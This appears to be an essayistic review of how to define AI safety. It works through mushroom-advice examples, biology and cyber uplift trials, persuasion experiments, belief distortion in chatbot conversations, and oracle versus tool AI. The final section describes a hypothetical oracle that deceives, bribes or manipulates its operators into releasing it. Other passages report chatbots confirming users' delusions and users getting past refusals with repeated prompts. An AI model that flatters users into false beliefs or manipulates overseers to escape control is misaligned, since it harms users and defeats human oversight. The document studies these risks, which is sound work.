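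The 2026 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), changes the wording and defines safety as an AI system's property of "being unlikely to cause harm", whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. The definition no longer mentions dangerous information, but the glossary still lists instructions for building weapons as an example of harmful content. "System" still means models plus components such as a chat interface. The change therefore answers Dobbe's first objection better than his second.

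Another problem with the new definition, which the engineers' definition avoids, is that it mentions how likely harm is but not how severe. If a foraging app told a million people a year that their mushroom was edible, and 50 of them ended up with liver failure, any one answer would be very unlikely to cause harm, yet hardly anyone would find the app acceptable. The same glossary defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so this would be easy to fix.

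### Content harm and action harm

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, accept the output view for text and reject it for operations such as payments and deletions. They write *a* for what the model does and out(*a*) for the text it emits. Content harm, which covers things like toxic language, defamation, leaked secrets and instructions for wrongdoing, is

h_c(out(*a*)),

where h_c is a function that assigns an amount of harm to a text. A function always returns the same value for the same input, so once the text is fixed, so is the harm. Li and Zhao state this consequence themselves. In their view, a piece of disinformation is "equally harmful whoever asked and whatever system surrounds it". It follows that a developer could, in principle, teach a model to recognise harmful texts from labelled examples, and could prevent the harm by not showing the text.

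Action harm depends on two things that the text does not contain. One is the authority that the operation uses, written auth(*a*). The other is the authority that the user granted, written *A*. An operation goes too far when

auth(*a*) ⊈ *A*,

which means that it uses at least one permission that is not among those granted. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder. The agent might use a tool that can only touch that folder or a tool that can touch the whole account, and the files might look the same afterwards, but only the first tool stays within *A*. A command to delete a customer's record is likewise an unremarkable string of characters. It can be routine or disastrous depending on what the user allowed. Since the same text can go with different amounts of harm, Li and Zhao conclude that no function of the output can measure action harm.

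That is a good argument, but it also counts against their account of content harm. It requires only one text that does different amounts of harm on different occasions, such as "this mushroom is edible."

| Who reads "this mushroom is edible" | The mushroom is an edible look-alike | The mushroom is a death cap |
|---|---|---|
| A forager who trusts the answer | He has a good dinner | He may die |
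| A mycologist who is testing the chatbot | She notes a correct answer | She notes an error |

Adding the user's question to the function does not solve the problem. A death cap grows out of a sac at the base of its stem, and the sac is often hidden in the soil. A forager who cuts the stem leaves the sac behind and does not know to mention it, so two foragers could send the same description and get the same reply even though one has a death cap and the other has its look-alike. Content harm therefore depends on at least the text, the mushroom and the reader.

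Several of the harms on Li and Zhao's list also depend on context. Showing someone a password leaks a secret only if the password still works and the person isn't its owner. A false story about a vaccine does little damage in a lesson on spotting false stories, but may do a lot when posted by an account with a million followers. Narayanan and Kapoor add that damaging text can be true, citing research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Someone could ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and then add the misleading context himself, which no one could detect by inspecting the summary.

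Li and Zhao could retreat to averages. Let *o* be a text, let *c* be a context (a particular mushroom and a particular reader), and let P(*c* | *o*) be the share of the text's appearances that happen in that context. The expected harm of the text is then

H(*o*) = Σ P(*c* | *o*) × h(*o*, *c*),

summed over all contexts. This is a function of the text again, provided that the shares stay the same. They don't stay the same when a company puts the model into a different product. To get the 50 poisonings in the foraging app, suppose that 1,000 of its million "edible" answers are about deadly mushrooms and that one reader in 20 eats the mushroom without checking. Now suppose a supermarket's shopping assistant also gives this answer a million times, almost always about mushrooms in a packet, and only ten of them are about deadly ones from somebody's garden. If readers check equally often, the expected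 number of poisonings is 0.5. The sentence is a hundred times more dangerous in the foraging app.

This weaker version of the output view would keep much of the original's usefulness, because the developer of the foraging app could still train the model to answer more cautiously. But it could no longer include the claim that the harm is the same whatever system surrounds the text.

A few kinds of content seem harmful in any context. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception to their thesis for AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children, which they consider wrong regardless of how it is used. They originally gave nonconsensual intimate images as another example, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. The line is probably hard to draw, since even Narayanan and Kapoor, who were arguing for the importance of context,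 misplaced an example. Li and Zhao include this among their open problems.

The action half of the distinction also has a gap, though Li and Zhao's wider account fills it. An agent permitted to spend £20 on wild mushrooms might buy death caps that a careless seller has mislabelled, and poison the household without exceeding its authority. Li and Zhao would say this fails a separate requirement, that the action accomplish what the user intended. The harm done by a text and the harm done by an operation therefore both depend on facts outside the text. A user can often write down an agent's permissions in advance, but nobody can write down every relevant fact about mushrooms and readers.

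### Models

Developers often talk about safe models, and they do much of their testing before anyone has decided how people will use the model. McDermid and colleagues call this "upstream" safety, which concerns factors that aren't specific to any one application, such as whether a model could evade human control or would explain how to make a bomb. On this view, a single sentence about a mushroom matters as evidence of a tendency, and a model is safer the less often it calls poisonous mushrooms edible.

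Narayanan and Kapoor deny that safety is a property of models, and suspect that people believe it is partly because that would be convenient. A company could establish that its model was safe and release it, and everyone would know whom to hold liable if the guarantee failed. But a model often lacks the information needed to tell whether a use is harmful, such as whether the essay it is writing is somebody's homework. They argue that a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering to be sure of never helping a bioterrorist, since most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary ones.

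Leveson goes further and denies that software of any kind can be unsafe by itself. Software is an abstraction, she writes, so it cannot catch fire or explode, and it releases only bits. She uses this point to argue for studying more than the software, although it closely resembles Howard's remark that models only calculate numbers and could be quoted in defence of the original argument. Her example is the navigation software of the Ariane 4 rocket. It worked safely there, but when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, it led to the loss of the rocket and its satellite, even though the software had not become any worse. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe a similar mistake at Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem of the 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The version in the MAX differed in important ways, nobody told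 the pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

A model's test score has the same weakness when used as evidence. It measures how the model performed on the test's questions, but foragers may ask different ones.

Safety is different from reliability, which means consistently doing what the designers intended, but people confuse the two. The definition of AI safety in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) mentions systems functioning as intended before it mentions preventing harm. An activity can be safe even if it uses unreliable information. Dobbe points out that aviation uses weather predictions that are sometimes wrong, and that flying remains safe because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. A reliable model can also contribute to harm. Kroll and colleagues discuss a model that American healthcare providers used to decide which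 patients needed extra care. It used past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill a patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, as even a perfect prediction of costs would have done. The model only supplied numbers, but the people who relied on them gave extra care to the wrong patients.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends a modest version of the model view. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This seems right as advice, but it doesn't show that a model by itself can be safe or unsafe. An engineer may make a bridge safer by ordering better steel, but it would still be odd to call the steel safe without knowing what she plans to build.

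Testing a model is still worthwhile because it can rule out some uses, just as testing steel can show that it is too weak for any bridge. A model that misidentifies four mushrooms in ten is unfit for any product that answers foragers' questions, and a developer can discover this without choosing a product. Similarly, Kroll and colleagues call properties such as benchmark performance necessary for responsible design but insufficient to establish safety.

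### Systems with people in them

If safety belongs to a whole system, the system must include everything that contributes to the harm. Leveson describes such a system as a loop. A controller compares the state of some process with its goals and sends a signal. An actuator turns the signal into a physical change, and sensors report the new state back to the controller. A person can fill any of these roles. She writes that a controller's unsafe decisions most often come from a mistaken understanding of the process, as when a pilot doesn't know that the aircraft is stalling.

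In this description, the forager is both the controller, because he decides what to cook, and the actuator, because he cooks it. The chatbot works roughly as a sensor, reporting on something he cannot judge for himself. If it reports "edible" when the mushroom is deadly, he can reason correctly from that report and still poison himself. An altimeter only displays a number, but engineers would still include it in a safety analysis, even though the pilot does the flying. So Leveson can hold that only physical things cause damage and still find that a text-only product makes a system unsafe.

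This approach also finds dangers that the other three miss. Safety engineers start from a loss they want to avoid, such as a poisoning, and look for hazards, the conditions of the system that could lead to it. Kroll and colleagues stress that a loss can occur even when every component has worked as specified. Suppose a chatbot correctly identifies a basket of morels and says that they are edible. Morels are edible when cooked but can make people ill when raw, and the user slices them into a salad. The hazard was that the chatbot didn't mention cooking and the user didn't know it was necessary. Checking only the model's accuracy would not reveal this hazard, because the chatbot's answer was true by ordinary standards.

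Under two definitions from outside this tradition, an adviser can be unsafe. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and assign deliberate attacks to security. One of their examples of a safety problem is a language model that gives incorrect medical advice to a user who relies on it, which is essentially the mushroom case. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define a field of research, so they don't say what "safe" describes. They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They reject narrower definitions that would limit the field to future catastrophes or to the methods of safety engineering. Their proposal would include work on wrong answers about food, as well as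 philosophical work on whether artificial agents would seek power.

Both definitions rely on the idea that an AI system can cause harm or that harm can come from it, so the original argument can return as a dispute about causation. Someone might accept both definitions and still insist that the forager caused the poisoning. Kroll and colleagues would reject the search for a single cause, because they think accidents come from several contributing factors. Their approach is sensible for preventing future accidents, but it is less helpful for deciding who is to blame for a past one.

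A drawback of the system view is that somebody must decide where the system ends. Kroll and colleagues include the organisation's incentives, its culture and even political and economic forces. With a boundary that wide, an analyst can connect almost any harm to almost any product, and two competent analysts may reach different verdicts on the same chatbot. A general-purpose chatbot is also part of many systems at once. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because no one can state safety requirements without a context.

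He is right that no test could show a chatbot to be safe for everything, but his conclusion seems too strong. Kitchen knives have many uses, but their makers design the handle for the likely ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. A company could make one for each of the most common things people ask its chatbot about, which would surely include food. Researchers have started to treat system safety assessment as a separate task, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives it a different section from evaluating systems.

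The reply about the footbridge was therefore right that "the bridge is unsafe" is shorthand, but it is shorthand for more than "crossing it is unsafe". It means that people who use the bridge in the expected way run an unacceptable risk because of its condition. "The chatbot is unsafe" can be shorthand for the same kind of claim, and whoever makes it should be able to specify which people and what use they mean. This is easy when a forager asks what he can eat, but harder when the user already intends harm, because the expected use is then in dispute.

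## How information leads to harm through the person who uses it

A chatbot can contribute to a poisoning by misleading a user, by enabling him to do what he already intends, or by changing what he wants. It may wrongly tell a forager that a death cap is edible, and he eats it. It may correctly identify a death cap for a cook who wants to kill his dinner guest. Or it may persuade a user who had no interest in wild food, over weeks of enthusiastic conversation, that supermarket food isn't good enough for him.

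These cases need different remedies. A more accurate model would save the forager but also help the murderer. A model that refused to discuss deadly mushrooms would slightly inconvenience the murderer and might leave the forager without a warning he needed. Neither change would do much for the third user, whose conversations may have contained no errors and nothing that a filter would catch.

A text-only system cannot poison anyone until somebody acts. Derczynski (2023) noted in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* that people can use text to bring about harm, and that some risks of language models turn into harms only under certain conditions. When the harm goes through a reader, it happens only if every step in a sequence occurs. The user must get an answer, believe it, decide to act, be able to act and do so, and somebody must get hurt as a result.

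### Where the chain can break

The developer directly controls only the answer. The model might identify the mushroom correctly, decline to judge from a description or ask what the base of the stem looks like. Software around the model can also block a reply before the user sees it. A wrong answer could also save the cook's guest, because the cook may throw away his death cap if the chatbot mistakes it for the edible look-alike.

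Next, the user has to believe the answer. He could compare it with a field guide or show the mushroom to a mycologist, but people who ask about their health often cannot check the answer this way. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of voice output in AI tools for self-diagnosis, points out that lay users have no training in interpreting symptoms or weighing rival diagnoses, so they have little independent basis for checking advice and are more easily swayed by it. Foragers who ask a chatbot are probably in a similar position, since someone who could check the answer would rarely need to ask.

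A user who believes the answer may still decide not to act on it. The forager might believe the mushroom is edible but leave it because he doesn't like mushrooms. The cook might lose his nerve or worry about prison. Fear of punishment deters people mainly at this link, and only those who know they are doing harm, so it doesn't protect the forager.

The first two cases differ most in how much ability the user needs. Anyone who can cook can follow bad advice about a mushroom, so lack of ability hardly ever protects a misled user. It does protect the public from people who want to do something difficult, such as growing a pathogen, because that takes equipment, materials and practical skill as well as information.

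Other people may still step in before the act is complete. The guest, for example, might recognise the mushroom on his plate. If he eats it, the harm depends on the dose and on how soon he gets treatment, which the original answer can delay. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical review, warns that smartphone apps that identify mushrooms are not accurate enough for safe use, and that their false reassurance may delay a visit to the doctor. It cites ANSES, the French health and safety agency, which advises against eating mushrooms that only an app has identified.

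Users also go back to the chatbot partway through the chain from information to harm. A forager who writes that he has stomach cramps gives it another chance to tell him to go to hospital, and an attacker whose first attempt failed can ask what went wrong.

### Counting the poisonings

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot whether a mushroom is edible. (The numbers here are invented, and gloomier than those for the foraging app.) In 1% of cases the chatbot wrongly replies "edible". Of the users who get this reply, 10% eat the mushroom without checking further, and the mushroom poisons 20% of those, since many misidentified species are merely unpleasant. The expected number of poisonings is

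1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 200.

Each share applies only to the people who got past the previous stage, and a change in one share can affect the others. If the company cuts wrong "edible" answers from 1% to 0.1% and nothing else changes, the expected number of poisonings falls to 20. But users who rarely catch the chatbot in an error may stop checking. If the share who eat without checking rises from 10% to 50%, the expected number is 100, so a tenfold reduction in errors only halves the harm.

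Some of the 200 people would have eaten a poisonous mushroom anyway, on the word of a guidebook or an uncle. Let *B* be the number of poisonings expected among the same million people without the chatbot. The difference that the chatbot makes is then

200 − *B*.

*B* depends on what people would have done instead. Suppose half of them would have left the mushroom alone and the other half would have used a guidebook that misleads 1% of its readers. If the other shares stay the same, *B* is 100. The chatbot then adds 100 poisonings, even though it is as accurate as the guidebook, because it gets more people to eat wild mushrooms. If all million would instead have asked an uncle who wrongly says "edible" 2% of the time, *B* is 400 and the chatbot prevents 200 poisonings.

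Even in the second case, 200 people ate a poisonous mushroom because the chatbot told them it was safe, and some of them probably had a reliable uncle they could have asked instead. Whether the poisonings the chatbot prevents make up for these is a question about responsibility, so it can't be settled by subtracting one number from the other.

Uplift comes from the same subtraction, applied to ability instead of harm:

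*U* = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best alternative),

where success means completing the harmful task. Some researchers report the ratio of the two probabilities instead of the difference. If 2% of people succeed with a library and 3% with a model, the uplift is one percentage point, or 1.5-fold, which sounds more alarming.

Harm depends on how many people try as well as on uplift. Among 1,000 people who would have tried anyway, an uplift of one percentage point means 10 more successes. If the model also encourages another 500 people to try, and 3% of them succeed, that adds 15 more. An experiment that recruits volunteers and gives them a task can measure the uplift, *U*, but not how many more people the model would encourage to try.

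### Advice that hurts the person who follows it

*Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems* (Mei, Kabir and colleagues, 2022) classifies text that can lead to physical harm by how much reasoning it takes to see the danger. Overtly unsafe text would cause harm if somebody followed it, and its wording is violent, as in "punch his face". Covertly unsafe text would also cause harm if somebody followed it, but its wording is innocent. The paper's example, "pour water on a grease fire", may sound sensible to someone who knows nothing about grease fires. Text is indirectly unsafe if it takes more inference to get from the words to an injury. A remark such as "she has no life" might contribute to self-harm in someone already at risk.

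They then divided covertly unsafe text by what is wrong with the system's information. The information may be limited, as when a system recommends almond milk to a user with a nut allergy. It may be incompatible, as when running for an hour and taking a certain drug both raise the heart rate but are dangerous together. Or it may be incorrect, as when a system advises holding down a person who is having a seizure. The categories can overlap. The answer about morels that didn't mention cooking them would count as limited information.

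The sentence about the white mushroom is harder to classify. Mei and colleagues assume that readers take a text literally, and they ask what would happen if somebody followed it. They therefore count "consume potatoes to cure cancer" as safe, because eating potatoes is safe, but as unsafe if it adds that no other treatment is necessary. Taken literally, "this mushroom is edible" gives the reader nothing to follow, whereas "you can fry this mushroom" would be covertly unsafe. To a forager who has just asked whether the mushroom is good to eat, the two sentences mean the same thing. Likewise, a cancer patient could infer from the potato sentence that no other treatment is necessary. The classification would probably work better if applied to a question together with its answer.

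In a well-known case that doctors at the University of Washington reported in August 2025, a 60-year-old man developed bromism after asking ChatGPT for diet advice. Bromism is a syndrome caused by long exposure to bromide, and doctors rarely see it today. The man was worried about the chloride in table salt. According to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, he asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet, then spent three months replacing his salt with sodium bromide, a former sedative that now has mainly non-dietary uses such as cleaning. He had bought it online, as Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reported, and he went to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* adds that he accused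 his neighbour of poisoning him.

A man ate bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT, and nothing stopped him. An online seller supplied the bromide, and apparently nobody who knew what it does saw him eating it. His doctors could not verify the exchange, however, so it is uncertain what ChatGPT told him. It may have recommended bromide as food, or it may have listed bromide as a substitute for chloride without saying for what purpose. The second answer could have been true, but the chatbot would have been at fault for not asking what he wanted the substitute for.

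If the man's account is right, the case shows that bad advice from a chatbot can put someone in hospital. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the people who asked similar questions and weren't harmed. It doesn't give *B* either, since a man determined to give up chloride might have read about bromide on a web page.

OpenAI directed reporters to its terms, in which it tells users not to rely on the output as their only source. That leaves the checking to the user, and this user didn't know there was anything to check. A spokesperson also said the company was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. This seems more promising because it changes the answer itself.

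Researchers have more data on models' answers than on what people do with them. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models tell patients what level of care they need, cites a study in which Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health written descriptions of patients. It recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and more care than the patient needed in 64.8% of minor cases that people could have handled at home.

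The 51.6% figure corresponds to the 1% in the mushroom calculation, because the patients were fictional and nobody had to decide anything. A real person with crushing chest pain might call an ambulance whatever the chatbot replied. But *CARE-Bench* also cites a survey in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. These people get their answers just before they decide, when an error can probably do the most damage.

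Other researchers have observed real users. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment offered to 5,960 American adults, which randomly assigned participants to a plain chatbot or one of two versions designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the medical safety of the conversations as similarly high in all groups, and users of the specialised versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Since every group had a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether having one left people better or worse off. Feeling prepared is also a weak sign of safety, because a patient might feel prepared after the chatbot had wrongly reassured them.

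### Help for someone who means harm

Mei and colleagues' categories don't help much with the second case. A reader can follow a laboratory protocol exactly without hurting anyone, because the harm comes from what they later do with the product. Researchers therefore measure uplift. They have studied it closely in biology, where a single successful attack could hurt a great many people.

The uplift is large when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert scores, the novices with models beat experts who had worked without them. The models alone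 often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the best out of them. The study had only 57 participants, 10 of whom did the written and multiple-choice tests, and all of them knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge carries over to laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model a sensitive biological procedure. They got safety training and a stocked laboratory, but no protocols or technical help. The models ran without the filters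 that companies use to block dangerous biological requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The measured uplift was slightly negative, at −1.4 percentage points, but with so few successes the difference means nothing. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, though chance could plausibly explain it. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers monitored, a larger share of the group with models had got that far.

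The models failed their users partly because they often proposed the wrong materials, so participants with models submitted their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the researchers, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Such errors protected the public here, though they could kill the forager. Some of the difficulty was physical. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle delicate equipment better than a paragraph can.

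This null result means that the trial failed to detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there was none. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. As a result, if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. In an analysis they designed after seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. So the trial is fairly good evidence that these models didn't make novices five times as likely to succeed at such tasks, but poor evidence against a doubling.

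The trial is also evidence about models from mid-2025. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a researcher who had worked on the trial noted that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of newer models. Whether the result would be the same today depends on what held the novices back. A more accurate model would fix the problem of wrong materials, but it might help less with poor manual skills. Anyone who cites the trial as proof that text can't help people do dangerous things in a laboratory mistakes the errors of particular models for a limit on text in general.

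The trial may have understated real uplift in other ways too. As METR's author points out, it measured what the models could do combined with how well the participants used them, and 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture for advice. It also tested only novices, so it can't show how much a model would help a team of experts. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain himself, and a model might or might not help him do that.

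The result surprised most experts, and METR's author reports that several people revised their estimates of the risk somewhat downwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They presumably thought that most people who gained the skill would never use it, or would fail at something else. These are informed guesses, but they illustrate that harm need not increase as much as ability does.

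A single uplift figure can also hide differences between kinds of help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) separates scientific help from help with practical execution, and making a plan from improving an existing one. In the chemical domain, experts detected no scientific uplift from the model, but its help in improving the practical side of existing plans came close to the framework's threshold for material uplift. A test limited to scientific questions would have missed this.

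Developers try to keep harmful information from malicious users by training models to refuse. Refusals seem to slow people down more than they stop them. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages, which would probably not deter an attacker with months to spare. Even with these refusals, novices with AI who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster than those without, although the difference was not statistically significant. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

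### Conversations that change what people want

The misled forager already wanted to eat, and the cook already wanted to harm someone, before they used the chatbot. In the third case, some of the person's motive comes from the conversation. This case is the hardest to study because researchers have to know what the person wanted beforehand.

In the first three experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging messages with a person or a language model that tried to persuade them, without being told which it was. A comparison group chatted with a model about a non-political subject. Competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did. The models raised it by 4.6 points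 more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and had been paid to research them.

The researchers instructed the models to persuade people by providing information, and the models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages as short and slow as the debaters', the models made about 12, and their advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching disappeared. Across the 13 groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well. The correlation with the number of claims does not prove that the claims persuaded people, but it makes it harder to separate providing information from influencing people, since the most persuasive models in these experiments provided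 large amounts of information.

The participants were also bad at spotting false claims. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of the persuader's claims that were false (0.05, where 1 would be perfect). This matters for the misled forager too, because his safety depends on knowing which answers to doubt.

In a fourth experiment, participants could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a model gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. Talking to the model therefore led people to act, although the act was harmless and cost them at most £1.

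The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new decision about donating after about four and a half months. This is less reassuring when people act soon after the conversation, such as someone who eats the mushroom the same evening. The participants were also paid volunteers, whose conversations typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and people who would have stopped after two minutes may be harder to persuade.

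*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines everyday use instead. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The study used a model to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 on whether they could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that went against their values. The screening excluded users who showed malicious intent, so the study covers the first and third cases described earlier but not the second.

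Conversations with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs made up 0.076% of the total. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Potential for distortion was much more common when people discussed relationships than when they wrote software. The chatbot most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with the user. For example, users said they suspected that their family or a government agency was following them, and the chatbot emphatically confirmed it. A friend who heard such a story might express doubt, which is one of the things that can keep a person from believing false information and causing harm because of it.

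The researchers also looked for signs that harm of this kind had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found them for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018%. They didn't detect any cases in which a user's value judgements had changed in this way. The direct evidence that chatbots change people's values is therefore weaker than the evidence that they change people's beliefs, although a person whose values had changed might not think anything was wrong.

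Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, because people who come to regret something may never return to the chatbot to report it. That is plausible, but the rates could also be too high. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level of severity. That level of agreement still allows for moderate cases being rated as severe. Because the rates are below one in a thousand, even a small proportion of false alarms would inflate them substantially.

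The study has no *B* either, because it did not include similar people without a chatbot. Some of the users who thought they were being followed would have thought so anyway. Psychiatrists have the same difficulty with individual patients. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a case of new-onset psychosis in a chatbot user, but caution that it is unclear to what extent such cases are new illnesses or existing ones that got worse.

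Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to the average conversation. A developer who trains a chatbot on such ratings may unintentionally make the problem worse. Some of these users had asked for complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and appeared to send them word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They still sent the messages themselves, but they had given up most of the doubting and deciding that can keep information from leading to harm.

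## Systems restricted to answering questions

Howard and Saba say that existing language models only supply information. Researchers worried about AI far more capable than any person had earlier proposed the same restriction as a safety measure. If such a system could only answer questions, people would carry out every act that followed from its answers, and they could reject bad suggestions.

### Oracles and tools

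Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this proposal in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They describe an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The word "except" implies that answering is a way of acting, so they reject premise 3. They treat premise 2 as something the builders would have to make true, and they criticise various methods of doing so. They conclude with a form of the weak claim, that an oracle might be safer than unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

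In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) explained why a system can still be dangerous if it can affect the world only through its answers. Suppose training has given it a goal that it could pursue better if its operators released it. It might then deceive or bribe them, or give answers whose small effects eventually lead to its release. Nobody knows how good a future system would be at this, so Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that at least one answer it could give would get it released. The experiments in which models out-persuaded debaters make this assumption slightly more plausible, though it is presumably easier to change someone's opinion of a policy than to talk an engineer into breaking a security rule.

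Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more optimistic. In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, he proposed "tool AI" and gave Google Maps as an example. It calculates the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would also start driving. Karnofsky thought that even very capable software could work like this, with people reading its recommendations and ignoring the ones they disliked. He accepted premise 2 as a description of a feasible design. He also relied on something like premise 3, because he treated displaying a plan as different in kind from executing it, but his argument requires only the weak claim that tools are much less dangerous than agents.

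Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied that driving directions are an unusually easy case. Travel time is simple to define, and drivers understand what a route is. A program asked for a plan to cure a disease has to search a vast number of plans, predict their effects and work out which effects the user would want to hear about. If it leaves out an important side effect, the user may approve a plan he would have rejected. Yudkowsky's objection is to premise 1, so he can grant premises 2 and 3. A bad plan is dangerous even if the program only displays it, and a person's approval is little protection if he cannot evaluate the plan.

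The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) that premise 2 would not stay true. A trading program that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose money to one that doesn't. He also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what data to collect and which experiments to run should learn faster. Owners would therefore have good reasons to remove the restriction. This is an objection to relying on oracles as a policy, and an oracle might still be safe while it remained one.

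### Forecasts that change what they predict

Armstrong and O'Rourke worry about manipulative answers, and Yudkowsky worries about bad plans, but an accurate answer can also do harm. A prediction is performative if publishing it changes the chance that it comes true. For example, predicting a bank run can make one more likely, because depositors often withdraw their money for fear that others will do so first.

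Suppose that a bank has a 0.1 chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. If an oracle publishes a forecast *p*, some depositors take fright, and the chance becomes

*q* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

The forecast is accurate only if *p* equals *q*, and solving *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*p* gives *p* = 0.5. The oracle's only accurate forecast is therefore 50%, and publishing it makes a run five times as likely.

An economist trying to be honest would have the same problem. If she published the original figure of 10%, the chance of a run would rise to 18%. If she corrected her forecast to 18%, it would rise to 24.4%. Each correction would make her forecast more accurate, but it would also make a run more likely.

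One might expect training for accuracy to produce the answer of 50%, but it need not. Developers can train a forecaster with a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. A common one penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. This works for rain, because forecasts don't affect the weather. For the bank, the expected penalty is

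*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = 0.1 + 0.6*p* − 0.6*p*².

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.100 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.154 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.100 |

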